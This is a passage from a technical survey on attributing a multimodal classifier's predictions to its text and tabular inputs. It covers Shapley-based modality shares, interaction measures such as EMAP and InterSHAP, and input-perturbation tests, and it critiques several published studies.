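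A classifier with several classes has a separate set of attributions for each class. For probabilities, signed scores are useless when summed over all classes. The probabilities always add up to 1, so whatever a feature adds to some classes it takes from others, and its scores sum to zero. Suppose the two modalities move three class probabilities like this:

| | Predicted class | Second class | Third class | Sum of absolute values |
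|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | +0.3 | −0.3 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Table | +0.1 | +0.3 | −0.4 | 0.8 |

The text's share is 75% for the predicted class but 43% over all classes. The first figure measures the text's share in the model's prediction, while the second also counts how the table moved probability between the other two classes. With only two classes, the two shares are equal, because each feature's scores for the two probabilities differ only in sign.

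Published studies differ in which classes they use for attribution. Katakam uses the predicted class, Pollard and Wray use the correct class, and Alihodzic and Skopljakovic Hubljar sum absolute values over all classes. When a prediction is wrong, attributions for the correct class don't explain the class the model predicted.

### MM-SHAP

Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, proposed a share based on absolute values for models that take images and text. Each text token and each image patch is a player. With φ_j for the Shapley value of player j:

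Φ_T = Σ |φ_j| over all text tokens,  Φ_I = Σ |φ_j| over all image patches

T-SHAP = Φ_T / (Φ_T + Φ_I)

T-SHAP is the text's share, and the image's share is the rest. Parcalabescu and Frank replace absent words with mask tokens and set the pixels of absent patches to zero. They use absolute values to capture whether the model uses a token, regardless of whether the token raises or lowers the prediction.

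They also argue against measuring a modality by how much accuracy falls without it. If a model is wrong both with and without an image, accuracy doesn't change, even if the image caused the mistake. The same problem can affect correct answers. A model that compares a caption about a cat with a picture of a dog will correctly answer that they don't match. That answer is still correct when the picture is removed, so accuracy doesn't fall even though the model used the picture.

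Six models were tested on captions in which a word or phrase might be wrong. The average text share was 51% for CLIP, 42% for LXMERT and between 56% and 62% for four versions of ALBEF. The shares were almost unrelated to accuracy, with correlations of about 0.02 in most tests. One version of ALBEF rejected every correct caption and still had a text share of 62%.

Parcalabescu and Frank cut the image into more patches when the text is longer, usually ending up with 16, to balance the number of players. An analyst can't do this with a table, because the number of columns is fixed however long the note is. Equal numbers of players also make a share near 50% hard to interpret, since random scores of similar size would produce it too. But the measure does respond to the input, as LXMERT's text share rose from 36% for matching captions to 63% for random ones.

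Parcalabescu and Frank average the shares over a dataset and justify this by the additivity of Shapley values. Additivity justifies averaging the signed values, but a ratio of absolute values isn't additive, which is why the two averages in the patient example differ. The shares also had a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points across records.

Recent work has extended MM-SHAP to other inputs, though not to text with tables. *Investigating Modality Contribution in Audio LLMs for Music* (2025) applies it to language models that answer questions about music. In *Dr. SHAP-AV*, Cappellazzo, Petridis and Pantic (2026) apply it to six models that recognise speech from sound and lip movements. They attribute the log-probability of each word fragment the model produces, then sum the absolute values over all fragments.

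Even when the noise was ten times as powerful as the speech, the audio had 38% to 46% of the attribution. Cappellazzo and colleagues interpret this as a persistent bias towards audio. But absolute values don't distinguish sounds that help the model from noise that misleads it, so these percentages don't measure how much useful information the model still got from the audio.

Other researchers have kept the performance-based measures that Parcalabescu and Frank rejected. *Multi-modal Data Spectrum* (2025) mentions MM-SHAP but chooses the perceptual score, partly for its simplicity. This score measures how far accuracy falls when a random input replaces one modality. For LXMERT on questions about images, the perceptual score was 41.6 for text and 32.5 for images, which would give text 56% of the total, compared with 51.5% under MM-SHAP.

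According to *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (2026), Shapley values for whole modalities typically divide a model's predictive performance among them. A reported "Shapley contribution" of 70% for text may therefore mean 70% of the accuracy gained, not 70% of the change in a prediction.

### Attention weights as shares

Parcalabescu and Frank give several reasons against using attention weights to calculate a modality's share, even though a transformer already computes them and, for each token, they add up to 1. A weight determines how much of one token's vector the model mixes into another, but a token with a low weight can still have a large effect on the output. The weights are never negative, so they can't show that a word lowered the prediction. A transformer also has many layers, each with several sets of weights, and there is no agreed way to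 combine attention within the text, within the image and between the two.

The cross-attention model by Brima and colleagues is an extreme case, because the attention weight on its clinical variables is always 1, however much they matter. In the readmission model, attention operates only inside BERT, so the tabular columns have no attention weights and a share based on attention cannot be calculated.

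*When Language Overrules* (2025) still uses attention to compare text with other inputs in large multimodal models. It reports one index for the balance of attention between modalities and another that corrects for the number of tokens. It describes both as statistics of how a model allocates attention, not as causal measures of importance.

### A zero that came from the reference

The reference can affect a modality's share even more than the combining rule does. Kamalov (2026), in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, measured this effect in a model that predicted whether patients with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's dementia within 36 months. The main experiment used 307 patients with complete records, 91 of whom developed it in that time.

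The data came from six modalities: four costly ones (brain measurements from MRI, amyloid values from PET scans, spinal fluid tests and a gene variant), cognitive tests and demographics. All were numbers or categories, with no free text. Kamalov hid every possible combination of the four costly modalities and calculated exact Shapley values with all six modalities as players. "Phantom attribution" is the absolute share that went to hidden modalities.

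The network turns each modality into one vector and combines the vectors with a transformer instead of using late fusion by concatenation. Kamalov compared five ways of handling a hidden modality. Mean imputation fills in the training average. Multiple imputation predicts plausible values from the rest of the record and averages over 20 attempts. A third method fills in the average and adds a flag for missing data. The fourth replaces the modality's vector with a learned placeholder, and the fifth removes the vector.

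| Method | AUROC | Phantom share, mean reference | Phantom share, background sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean imputation | 0.881 | 0.000 | 0.178 |
| Multiple imputation | 0.892 | 0.207 | 0.226 |
| Average plus flag | 0.897 | 0.118 | 0.117 |
| Learned placeholder | 0.893 | 0.197 | 0.135 |
| Removal | 0.895 | 0.190 | 0.131 |

With the background sample as the reference, 12–23% of the absolute attribution went to modalities hidden from the model. This share rose with the number of hidden modalities, from 5–10% with one hidden to 28–45% with all four hidden. PET scans received the most attribution while hidden.

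Under the mean reference, a modality hidden by mean imputation has a Shapley value of zero in any model. Its inputs already equal the reference values, so adding it as a player changes nothing. Mean imputation therefore appears perfect here only because of how the reference is defined.

A background sample breaks this match because a model's output for an average value usually differs from its average output. Suppose half the training patients have a low amyloid value and a predicted risk of 10%, and the other half have a high value and a risk of 60%. The average risk is 35%. If the risk rises only at high values, a patient with an average value might have a risk of 15%. Filling in the average value then gives a prediction 20 percentage points below the sample's average, and the method attributes that difference to PET even though the patient was never scanned. In a linear model, both references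 would give PET zero attribution if the sample had the same average as the training data.

Kamalov recommends the background sample as the default and argues that nobody can interpret a phantom share without knowing the reference. Likewise, if the hospital filled in a missing sodium value with the average in the readmission model, sodium would receive no attribution against an average patient but probably some against a sample of real patients.

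It is less clear how much of the phantom attribution is a fault. Kamalov suggests that some of it may reflect real information, because doctors don't order PET scans or spinal fluid tests at random. That explanation doesn't fit the main experiment well, because its models learned from patients with complete records and Kamalov chose which data to hide.

The description of the method is also inconsistent. Kamalov writes that a modality outside a set of players takes the same substitute values that the model received. Taken literally, this would make the phantom share zero for all five methods, so the calculation presumably used the two references instead.

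### Turning attribution tables into prose

Kamalov then asked language models to turn the attributions into short reports for doctors. Three versions of Qwen2.5 (3, 7 and 14 billion parameters) and Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote 51,200 reports about 40 of the patients. The prompts ranged from a plain request to a fixed template with automatic checks.

With the plain request, the Qwen models mentioned a missing modality only 48% of the time. Naming the missing modalities in the prompt raised this to 88%, and claims that used them as evidence fell from about 2% to 0.1%. However, some reports wrongly declared a modality missing, most often under this prompt. The template eliminated that error.

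The reports were least accurate about whether a missing test would change the prediction. Kamalov could check these claims by restoring the hidden data and running the model again. Without automatic checks, the Qwen models were right in 27% to 41% of cases, and their errors came mostly from overstating the value of another test. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made the opposite mistake and was right in 6% to 17% of cases when it wrote free prose. Checking each claim against the model raised the figures to 69% and 99.9%.

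PET's small contribution in the attribution table came from substitute values, not a real scan. The table therefore lacks the information needed to support the claim, made in some reports, that a PET scan was unlikely to matter.

Kamalov found that a one-unit increase in phantom attribution doubled the odds that a claim cited a missing modality as evidence. One unit is the full range from 0% to 100%, so an increase from 12% to 23% would raise the odds by only about 8%.

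About 12% to 14% of the Qwen reports' claims about whether a feature raised or lowered the risk also contradicted the attributions, and automatic checks didn't lower this rate. Larger models did better, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 made almost no such errors. These figures come from a language model judge calibrated on 24 reports. Another language model drafted the annotations for those reports, and one doctor confirmed them.

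### What to report with a share

A reader needs six pieces of information to interpret a modality share. For the readmission model, they could look like this, with invented ranges in the last two rows:

| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Players | The whole note and the whole table, as two players |
| Reference | A blank note and average values in every column, with a logit of −1.10 |
| Output scale | The logit for readmission |
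| Combining rule | The absolute value of each modality total, divided by the sum of both |
| Spread over records | A text share of 41% to 78% for the middle half of 1,000 test patients |
| Spread over retrained models | An average text share of 52% to 66% over ten training runs |

Splitting a modality into smaller players can change its total, and measuring the output in logits instead of probabilities can change its share. For a classifier with several classes, the description of the output has to name the class as well as the scale. If the analyst attributes the fused vector instead of words and columns, the description of the players should include the width of each branch.

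Results can vary between test examples and between training runs. *Lluna* (2026) reports the mean and median contribution of each modality, along with how often it was positive and how often it was the largest. It states that these figures describe variation between test examples for one fixed model, not uncertainty over training runs. Kamalov trained the dementia models on five divisions of the data with three random seeds each. Under mean imputation, the phantom share was 0.178, with a 95% interval of 0.154 to 0.202 over those fifteen runs.

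A hospital auditing the classifier it already uses needs to measure how the totals for notes and columns vary across patients, but it doesn't have to retrain the model. A researcher who claims that notes matter more than columns for predicting readmission needs to do both, because another model trained on the same records might have different totals.

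## Interaction and overlap between text and table

Models that combine text and table in very different ways can have the same modality share. Take three models whose output runs from 0 to 1. The first adds the two modalities, the second needs both of them to reach 1, and the third needs either one. For one record, with the text and the table as the only players, their outputs are:

| Input | Adds | Needs both | Needs either |
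|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Text only | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Table only | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Text and table | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley value of each modality** | **0.5** | **0.5** | **0.5** |
| **Drop after removing one modality** | **0.5** | **1** | **0** |

In the model that needs both inputs, the text adds 0 to the output if it is added before the table and 1 if it is added after. In the model that needs only one input, whichever it is, the text adds 1 if it is added before the table and 0 if it is added after. The average over the two orders is 0.5 in both models. A removal test measures only the effect of adding the text second, so a model with a 50% text share could lose half, all or none of its output when the text is removed.

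The effect of joining second minus the effect of joining first is the interaction:

interaction = v(text and table) − v(text) − v(table) + v(neither)

The interaction is 0 for the first model, +1 for the second and −1 for the third. A positive value means that the modalities depend on each other, and a negative value means that each can replace the other. With two modalities, the drop after removing one always equals its Shapley value plus half the interaction.

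### When the note repeats a column

Records often contain the same fact in both the text and the table. For example, a doctor writes "72-year-old" in the note, and the age column contains 72. If the two sources always agree, the training data don't determine which one the model should use. Suppose the right model adds 0.04 logits per year of age. One network could take the age from the note and ignore the column, another could do the opposite, and a third could give each source a weight of 0.02. All three make the same predictions for every consistent record, but the text's share of the age effect is 100%, 0% and 50%, respectively.

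The weights then depend on something other than the data, such as the random starting point or the penalty on large weights. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) describes the effect of the penalty in linear models. Lasso, which penalises the absolute size of the weights, tends to pick one feature from a correlated group. Elastic Net also penalises the squares of the weights, and it spreads the weight over the group because two weights of 0.02 have half the squared penalty of one weight of 0.04. In a fusion classifier, two training runs could settle on different sources for the same fact.

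Overlap also makes it hard to tell which of the three models a network has learned. If a fact always appears in both the text and the table or in neither, only the first and fourth rows of the table above occur in the data, and the three models agree on those rows. They differ only when one source has the fact and the other doesn't. The training data contains no such cases, yet every method that removes or replaces one modality depends on the model's output for them. For example, if an analyst replaces a 72-year-old's columns with those of a 45-year-old, the model receives a note about a 72-year-old and a table that gives the age as 45, and its output may be arbitrary.

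Removing one source at a time can also make a duplicated fact look unimportant. In the model that needs only one of the two sources, removing either has no effect, but removing both eliminates the fact's entire contribution. The court study's joint ablation of clerks' notes and prior labels fits this pattern.

### Filling in what is absent

Researchers disagree about what Shapley methods should put in place of an absent feature. With S for the features that are present, the two main options are:

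- Independent: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]. The absent values come from other patients, whatever the present features are.
- Conditional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest) | X_S = x_S]. The absent values come only from cases that match the present features.

If the note still contains "72-year-old", independent filling-in may insert an age of 45 in the table, while conditional filling-in always inserts 72. Papers also call independent filling-in "interventional" or "marginal", and conditional filling-in "observational".

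A column that the model ignores shows the difference most clearly. Suppose a model reads from the note whether a patient is elderly and outputs 1 if so and 0 if not. Half of all patients are elderly, so the average output is 0.5. A column records the same fact, but the model doesn't use it. For an elderly patient, there is a gap of 0.5 to divide:

| | Text | Ignored column |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.50 | 0 |
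| Conditional | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With conditional filling-in, the column gets credit because it shows what the note must contain. If the column is added first, every matching note describes an elderly patient, so the expected output rises from 0.5 to 1. Adding the column after the note doesn't change the expected output.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a similar example to argue for independent filling-in. They argue that an attribution should measure how a model's inputs cause its output, and that an analyst can change the column without changing the note. Relations between age and note-writing in the hospital are irrelevant to that measurement. The attribution of 0.25 does not break the null-player axiom, because the axiom applies to v, and under conditional filling-in the column changes v even though it doesn't change the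 model's output.

The numerical tests by Janzing and colleagues add little to their argument. On simulated data and smartphone movement data, independent filling-in came closer than the alternative to the correct attributions of a linear model. But they define the correct attribution as the weight times the feature's distance from its average, which is what independent filling-in gives for any linear model, so the tests could hardly have favoured the alternative.

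Conditional filling-in is useful because it tests the model on realistic records and can reveal indirect dependence. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years without using body mass index. Conditional filling-in still gave body mass index some credit, because it correlates with features that the model does use. They suggest that this could expose a model that relies indirectly on an excluded sensitive feature. For example, a hospital might delete the insurance column but still have notes that hint at a patient's insurance.

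"True to the Model or True to the Data?" concludes that the choice depends on the purpose. A refused loan applicant wants to know how the bank's model works, so the attribution should be "true to the model", which means filling in missing features independently of the known ones. On real loan data, setting the top-ranked features to their averages lowered the predicted odds of default much more when the ranking came from independent filling-in than when it came from conditional filling-in. However, the test favours independent filling-in by design, because in a linear model that method's attribution for a feature is the change in output from setting the feature to its average.

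A biologist who wants to find the genes behind a drug response needs attributions that reflect the data rather than the model. Chen and colleagues simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a Lasso model. Conditional filling-in recovered more of the 40 than independent filling-in, because it also credited genes that the Lasso had dropped in favour of correlated ones. Fitting an Elastic Net and filling in independently worked about as well and took seconds instead of six hours.

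For a fusion classifier, conditional filling-in can erase the differences between models. Return to the three models, and let half the patients have the fact in both sources and half in neither. The average output is 0.5 for all three:

| | Adds | Needs both | Needs either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text present, table filled in independently | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Text present, table filled in conditionally | 1 | 1 | 1 |
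| Interaction, independent | 0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Interaction, conditional | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Conditional filling-in correctly shows that the two sources are interchangeable in the data. An analyst who wants to know how the network uses them needs independent filling-in, even though it relies on contradictory records. Independent filling-in, which Burton and Al Moubayed's masker uses, is also more practical, because conditional filling-in would require realistic notes that fit a given set of columns.

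*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third option, which uses assumptions about what causes what and separates direct from indirect effects. If the recorded age influences what the doctor writes, an age column that the model ignores still gets credit, all of it for its indirect effect. If the patient's actual age determines both the column and the note, changing the column would not change the note, so the column gets no credit. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice controversial.

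### EMAP

One way to measure interaction is to delete it from a model's predictions and see whether they get worse. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, introduced a method for this called EMAP, short for empirical multimodally-additive function projection. They developed it for images and text. For N patients with notes t and columns c, it would work like this:

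1. Run the model on every combination of a note and a set of columns, N² in total.
2. For each note, average the outputs over all sets of columns. For each set of columns, average the outputs over all notes.
3. Add the patient's two averages and subtract the overall average, μ.

f̂(t_i, c_i) = (1/N) Σ_j f(t_i, c_j) + (1/N) Σ_j f(t_j, c_i) − μ

Hessel and Lee prove that no other sum of a text term and a second-modality term has a smaller squared error over all N² combinations. The method needs a million outputs for 1,000 patients, but with late fusion by concatenation, the text branch runs only 1,000 times and just the head runs a million times.

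The projection does remove interaction. On a task that Hessel and Lee built so that the answer depends on the product of two inputs, it lowered a neural network's accuracy from 99.0% to 53.8%, which is close to chance. It also lowered the accuracy of LXMERT, an image-and-text transformer, from 70.3% to 40.5% on questions designed to require both the image and the text.

They then tested seven image-and-text tasks from social media that nobody had designed that way. On six of them, the additive projection of the best model performed almost as well as the model itself. For the sentiment of Twitter posts, a linear model reached 76.1%, the best nonlinear model 80.9%, and the additive projection of that nonlinear model 80.7%. Nearly all of the improvement over the linear model therefore remained without any interaction between image and text, and presumably came from nonlinear processing within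 each modality. So if a head with hidden layers beats a linear head, which has no interaction in the logit, this doesn't show that the network combines words with columns.

However, unchanged accuracy doesn't prove that a model has no interaction. Suppose that, for each patient, the fact is equally likely to appear in both sources, in the text only, in the table only or in neither. For the model that needs both, EMAP changes the outputs from 1, 0, 0 and 0 to 0.75, 0.25, 0.25 and −0.25. Every output moves by 0.25, but none crosses a threshold of 0.5, so accuracy doesn't change. The same happens with the model that needs either.

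Hessel and Lee point out that additive models can fit 14 of the 16 possible functions of two yes/no inputs. The two exceptions depend on whether the inputs match. With three yes/no features in each modality, additive models did not perfectly fit any of more than five million randomly drawn functions.

EMAP combines text and tabular inputs independently, so most of its N² combinations pair one patient's note with another patient's table values. If the text and table overlap heavily in content, EMAP's averages come largely from records whose note and table values contradict each other.

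### InterSHAP

InterSHAP measures interaction in the output itself and needs no correct labels. Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues, in *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models*, base it on the Shapley interaction index. For modalities i and j out of M:

φ_ij = Σ_{S ⊆ M∖{i,j}} [ |S|! (M − |S| − 2)! / (2(M − 1)!) ] × [ v(S ∪ {i,j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S) ]

The second bracket is the interaction defined earlier, measured with the other modalities in S present. The part that belongs to one modality alone, φ_ii, is its Shapley value minus its interactions. InterSHAP is the sum of the absolute interactions divided by the sum of all absolute terms. For one record with text and table, this simplifies to:

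InterSHAP = |interaction| / ( |v(text) − v(neither)| + |v(table) − v(neither)| + |interaction| )

The score is 0% for the model that adds, 100% for the model that needs both and 33% for the model that needs either. It also distinguishes between the two readmission models in the opening example, which both have a 70% text share. The first scores 0%, and the second scores 60% because the interaction accounts for 0.90 of the 1.50 logits.

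For a whole dataset, Wenderoth and colleagues average each term over the records before taking absolute values, so interactions with opposite signs cancel. They tested this version on artificial data with two modalities of about 100 numbers each:

| Where the information is | InterSHAP of a neural network |
|---|---|
| In one modality only | 0.2% |
| Only in the combination of both | 98.0% |
| The same in both | 38.6% |
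| Nowhere (random data) | 57.8% |

The first two results are what a good measure should give. The third is ambiguous. A network trained on duplicated information could use one source (0%), add the two (0%), respond to either (33%) or require both (100%), and various mixtures of these could produce 38.6%. The last result shows that the score measures how a network behaves, not whether the behaviour is useful. EMAP found almost no effect on the random data, where there was no accuracy to lose.

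Wenderoth and colleagues also applied InterSHAP to a classifier that identifies blood cells from RNA and protein measurements. Interaction made up 1.9% of its behaviour with early fusion, 1.5% with intermediate fusion and 0.4% with late fusion. Late fusion joined the modalities just before the output layer. If that layer is linear, the 0.4% comes entirely from converting logits to probabilities.

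That conversion could also explain their finding that predictions of rare cell types depended mostly on interaction. For one rare type, the probability rose from a starting value of 0.7% to 52.9%. If two modalities produced that rise through equal, additive contributions to the logit, either alone would raise the probability only to about 8%, and InterSHAP would be 71% without any interaction in the logit. An analyst should therefore calculate the score on logits for a rare outcome such as death after surgery.

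The InterSHAP test closest to a text-and-table classifier used intensive-care records with 24 hours of measurements and five columns such as age, but no clinical notes. InterSHAP scores were 1.2% and 6.8% for two models that predicted a group of diagnosis codes, and 11.0% and 12.3% for two that predicted mortality. Using EMAP to remove the interaction changed the F1 score by at most about one percentage point.

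*MSCR* (2026) used InterSHAP to show that its training method increases interaction between audio and video. Because the score ignores the sign of interactions, an increase could mean that a model combines its inputs more or that it treats them as more interchangeable. *MSCR* also counts how often the joint model is right when audio alone and video alone each give the wrong prediction, which is better evidence that the model combines them usefully.

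### MultiSHAP

Neither EMAP nor InterSHAP identifies which words and columns interact. *MultiSHAP* (Wang and Wang, 2025) calculates the same interaction index for every pair of image patch and text token, and keeps the sign. For the readmission patient, the equivalent would be a grid of 400 tokens by ten columns. If the interaction between "lives alone" and recent admissions raised her risk, those cells should be positive. If the model could take her age from either source, the cell for "71" and the age column should be negative.

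A negative value can have more than one cause, though. Wang and Wang interpret it as conflict or redundancy, but a model that gives less weight to three earlier admissions when the note describes them as planned would also have a negative cell, even though the note and the table don't repeat each other.

The synergy ratio summarises the grid by dividing the sum of its positive values by the sum of all absolute values. On four image-and-text datasets, the average ratio was between 0.52 and 0.56. These values are hard to interpret because random positive and negative errors of similar size would give about 0.50. The ratio also doesn't show whether an answer is right. For example, a model correctly answered "no" to "Are both dogs white?" with a ratio of 0.41, but gave the wrong colour for a bottle top with a ratio of 0.62.

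The grid takes a lot of computation because each additional pair adds to the work. Wang and Wang sampled 128 sets of players per record, which took 70 seconds on a laptop. With 128 sets, the patient's 4,000 pairs would need up to 512,000 interaction estimates, and many more predictions if each absent column is averaged over background patients.

### Partial information decomposition

Partial information decomposition measures how much the modalities reveal about the output. It divides that information into four parts:

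I(text, table; output) = R + U_text + U_table + S

R is redundant information, which either modality provides. U_text and U_table are unique to one modality, and S is synergistic information, which only the two together provide. One common definition of the text's unique information is:

U_text = min_q I_q(text; output | table)

The minimum is over all distributions q that keep the relation between each modality and the output but may change the relation between the modalities. If the text and the table relate to the output in the same way, they are identical under some q. Under that q, the text adds nothing once the table is known, so its unique information is zero.

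Amit, Kashyap and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations*, turn this into a modality share:

C_text = U_text / (U_text + U_table)

One method groups a network's internal vectors into clusters and uses them to estimate the information unique to each modality, the information both share, and the information they provide only together. Its score counts only the unique information. The experiments on networks all used images and text. Suppose a note repeats all ten columns of a table and adds one minor detail. The columns then have no unique information, so the text gets 100%, even if the network takes age, sodium and admissions from the columns.

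The score is also undefined for symmetric models, because both unique parts are zero. Amit and colleagues nevertheless report about 50% for each input when they add or multiply two random numbers with the same distribution. These results probably come from small clustering errors of similar size in both inputs. Another of their tests raises the same concern, because replacing the text given to an image-and-text model with meaningless filler lowered the text's share only from 57.4% to 52.3%.

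Partial information decomposition, like conditional filling-in, measures relations in the data, so a column that the network ignores still provides redundant information if it matches the note.

### The measures side by side

The measures give the results below for the three models. The Shapley, InterSHAP and MultiSHAP rows use the single record from the beginning, with one word and one column as the MultiSHAP pair. The other rows assume that the four combinations of text and table are equally common.

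| Measure | Adds | Needs both | Needs either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text share from Shapley values | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| InterSHAP | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| MultiSHAP interaction | 0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Accuracy lost with EMAP | None | None | None |
| Redundant information, bits | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Unique information, bits | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Synergistic information, bits | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Text share of unique information | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined |

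The measures differ most on the model that adds, which has no interaction but the most synergistic information. Its output can be 0, 0.5 or 1, and neither input alone is enough to determine which. "Synergy" in MultiSHAP therefore means something different from synergy in an information decomposition. The decomposition also can't distinguish the model that needs both inputs from the model that needs either, because swapping the zeros and ones turns one into the other. If the text and the table always match, the decomposition assigns all three models one bit of redundant information and nothing else.

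The papers that introduce these measures don't test them on a classifier that combines free text with table columns. EMAP and InterSHAP need only a model's outputs, so they would work on such a classifier without changes. For the readmission patient, InterSHAP would need the same 202 predictions as the Owen totals. Also reporting the four underlying outputs would show the sign that the score leaves out.

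## Testing a modality total by changing the inputs

An analyst can test a modality total by changing the inputs and running the model again. Blanking removes a whole modality, swapping replaces it with another patient's, and editing changes one fact. Because the model stays the same, these three tests measure how much it relies on the changed input. Retraining without a modality produces a new model, so it measures how useful that modality's data are.

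### Blanking one modality

Blanking replaces the note or the columns with the reference and measures how far the output moves. In the second readmission model from the opening example, blanking the note lowers the patient's logit by 1.50 and blanking the columns lowers it by 0.90. The Shapley totals were 1.05 for the note and 0.45 for the columns.

Both results put the note first. With two modalities and the same reference, the drop from blanking a modality equals its Shapley value plus half the interaction, so blanking can never reverse the order of the Shapley totals, and the agreement doesn't confirm that order. The drops can be used to calculate the interaction, however. They add up to 2.40, and subtracting the gap of 1.50 gives an interaction of 0.90.

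Integrated gradients and blanking can give different results even when both are calculated correctly, because of the path integrated gradients uses. In the earlier t × a² example, integrated gradients attributes only a third of the output to the text, but blanking the text removes the entire output.

A large drop may also come from an unusual reference, such as 400 padding tokens. Repeating the test with a second reference is a better check than comparing the result with Shapley values based on the first. Another remedy is to train the model on incomplete records. *Unbiased Dynamic Multimodal Fusion* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for combinations of text, images, audio and video, but not for table columns. The network also learns to predict from each modality alone, and reliance is measured by how far the class logits move when a modality is dropped. In an emotion classifier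 that used voices and faces, dropping audio accounted for 80% of the total change and dropping video for 20%, however much noise was added to the video. This training makes the outputs for incomplete records meaningful, but it changes the model, so a hospital can't use it to audit a classifier it already has.

Gapp and colleagues also measure each modality's contribution by blanking inputs, which they call occlusion. Their measure works with any type of model. According to Kamalov, they applied it to some clinical tasks that combine images with text and others that combine images with tables, using only patients with complete data.

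### Reliance and information in VT-Bench

Jia, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *VT-Bench*, compare what a model relies on with what the data contain. Their eleven prediction datasets pair images with tables and include no free text, although one table has statistics computed from written pet descriptions. They replace one branch's output with its average over the training set and record the rise in error, Δ. The contribution ratio is:

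image contribution = Δ_image / (|Δ_image| + |Δ_table|)

A negative value means the model did better without the image. The second measure, the informativeness ratio, divides the error of the best image-only model by the error of the best table-only model, so a value above 1 means the table is more informative.

These are some of the results for late fusion by concatenation, with accuracy in the first three columns:

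| Task | Best image-only model | Best table-only model | Concatenation | Image contribution | Table contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 71.9% | 69.9% | 72.2% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Breast cancer | 57.4% | 54.6% | 50.3% | 0.9% | 99.1% |
| Vehicle type | 87.9% | 98.3% | 95.3% | 60.6% | 39.4% |
| Speed of pet adoption | 37.1% | 41.4% | 33.4% | −80.1% | 19.9% |

The X-rays contain information about pneumonia, since a model that used only X-rays beat every table-only model. But blanking them did not reduce the concatenation network's accuracy. The network may not have used them, or the table may have supplied the same information. For vehicles, the table was more informative, but the network relied more on the image.

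The contribution ratio doesn't show how large the effect is. If blanking the image changes one answer from right to wrong and blanking the table changes none, the image's contribution is 100%. The ratio also leaves out changes in the logit that don't change the predicted class.

For classification, the reported informativeness ratios match the ratio of the two accuracies, although the definition uses the ratio of errors. The reported value for vehicle type is 1.12, but errors of 12.1% and 1.7% give a ratio of about 7. Both versions rank the same modality first.

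The reference has a large effect on the contribution ratio. When the concatenation network predicted hospital length of stay, the image's contribution was 40% with the average vector, 96% with an all-zero vector and 4% with a vector filled with the smallest value in the training embeddings. Across three datasets and four models, the ratio kept its original sign in only 63.4% of cases under other references, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Jia and colleagues also report that estimating the average from less training data never changed a sign. However, the values they list for that check don't match their main results, with the image's contribution to length of stay at −12% to −14% in the check and +40% in the main results.

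Blanking either modality alone improved the concatenation network's predictions of a patient's breathing rate. Blanking both made the models' predictions much worse on average. Jia and colleagues conclude that each modality is useful but that adding the second one interferes with the model's predictions. Overlap between the image and the table could also explain part of this result.

### Swapping the note with another patient's

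A swapped note is real text, so it avoids the problem with blank notes. Some teams use both tests. *iStructTab* (2026), which classifies skin lesions from images and table columns, removes, corrupts and mismatches each input and measures how much accuracy changes.

Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2025), in *On the Risk of Misleading Reports*, swapped inputs between patients with opposite diagnoses. They gave six vision-language models chest X-rays with radiology reports, and eye scans with clinical notes, without training the models on either task. Their main measure, the negative flip rate, is the fraction of all records that a model classified correctly before the swap and incorrectly after it. Swapping the reports gave Qwen-2 VL a rate above 0.75 on the chest X-rays. Swapping images had little effect on the models.

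Restrepo and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance on text. The swaps show that predictions usually follow the text when the two inputs conflict, but that isn't always a fault. A report may state the diagnosis outright, and a model that relies on it could be right on every real record. The same model would be wrong on every swapped record, because the test still counts the original diagnosis as correct.

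The measured effect of swapping notes also depends on how patients are paired. If 20% of patients are readmitted and an analyst swaps notes at random, only 32% of patients receive a note from someone with the opposite outcome. Swapping only between patients with opposite outcomes gives a larger effect, so results from the two methods aren't comparable.

Either version can pair a note with columns that contradict it. For the readmission model, the analyst could reduce this problem by swapping notes between patients with similar ages, stays and numbers of earlier admissions. The test then measures how much the model relies on the parts of the note that those columns don't determine.

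Swapping inputs is a more independent check on a modality share than blanking them, because it uses a different reference. If the note moves the logit far more than the columns do when inputs are blanked, but not when they are swapped, part of the note's apparent importance probably comes from the blank note itself.

### Editing one fact

The readmission patient's note and her age column both give her age as 71. To find out which source the model uses, an analyst can change the age to 51 in one place at a time and then in both. Suppose the logit changes like this:

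| Edit | Change in logit |
|---|---|
| Age column only | −0.05 |
| Note only | −0.55 |
| Both | −0.65 |

The model takes the age mainly from the note. Blanking couldn't show this because it removes every other fact at the same time. Only the first two edits make the record contradict itself. The third edit's effect is close to the sum of the other two.

A few edits can't confirm a 70% share, because they cover only a few facts. They can cast doubt on a particular phrase's score, but the results need careful interpretation. In the opening example, "missed two follow-up appointments" had an attribution of +0.75. If the analyst changes "missed" to "attended" and the logit hardly moves, the attribution may still be right. The model may respond to any mention of follow-up appointments, and the attribution was measured against a blank note, not a note saying the patient attended.

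Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Modality Decides?*, turn edits into a modality share for classifiers that use images and text. Their method, counterfactual modality attribution, works like this:

1. Two generative models propose changes to the image and to whole lines or sentences of the text.
2. The classifier's scores steer the search towards changes that make the original prediction less likely.
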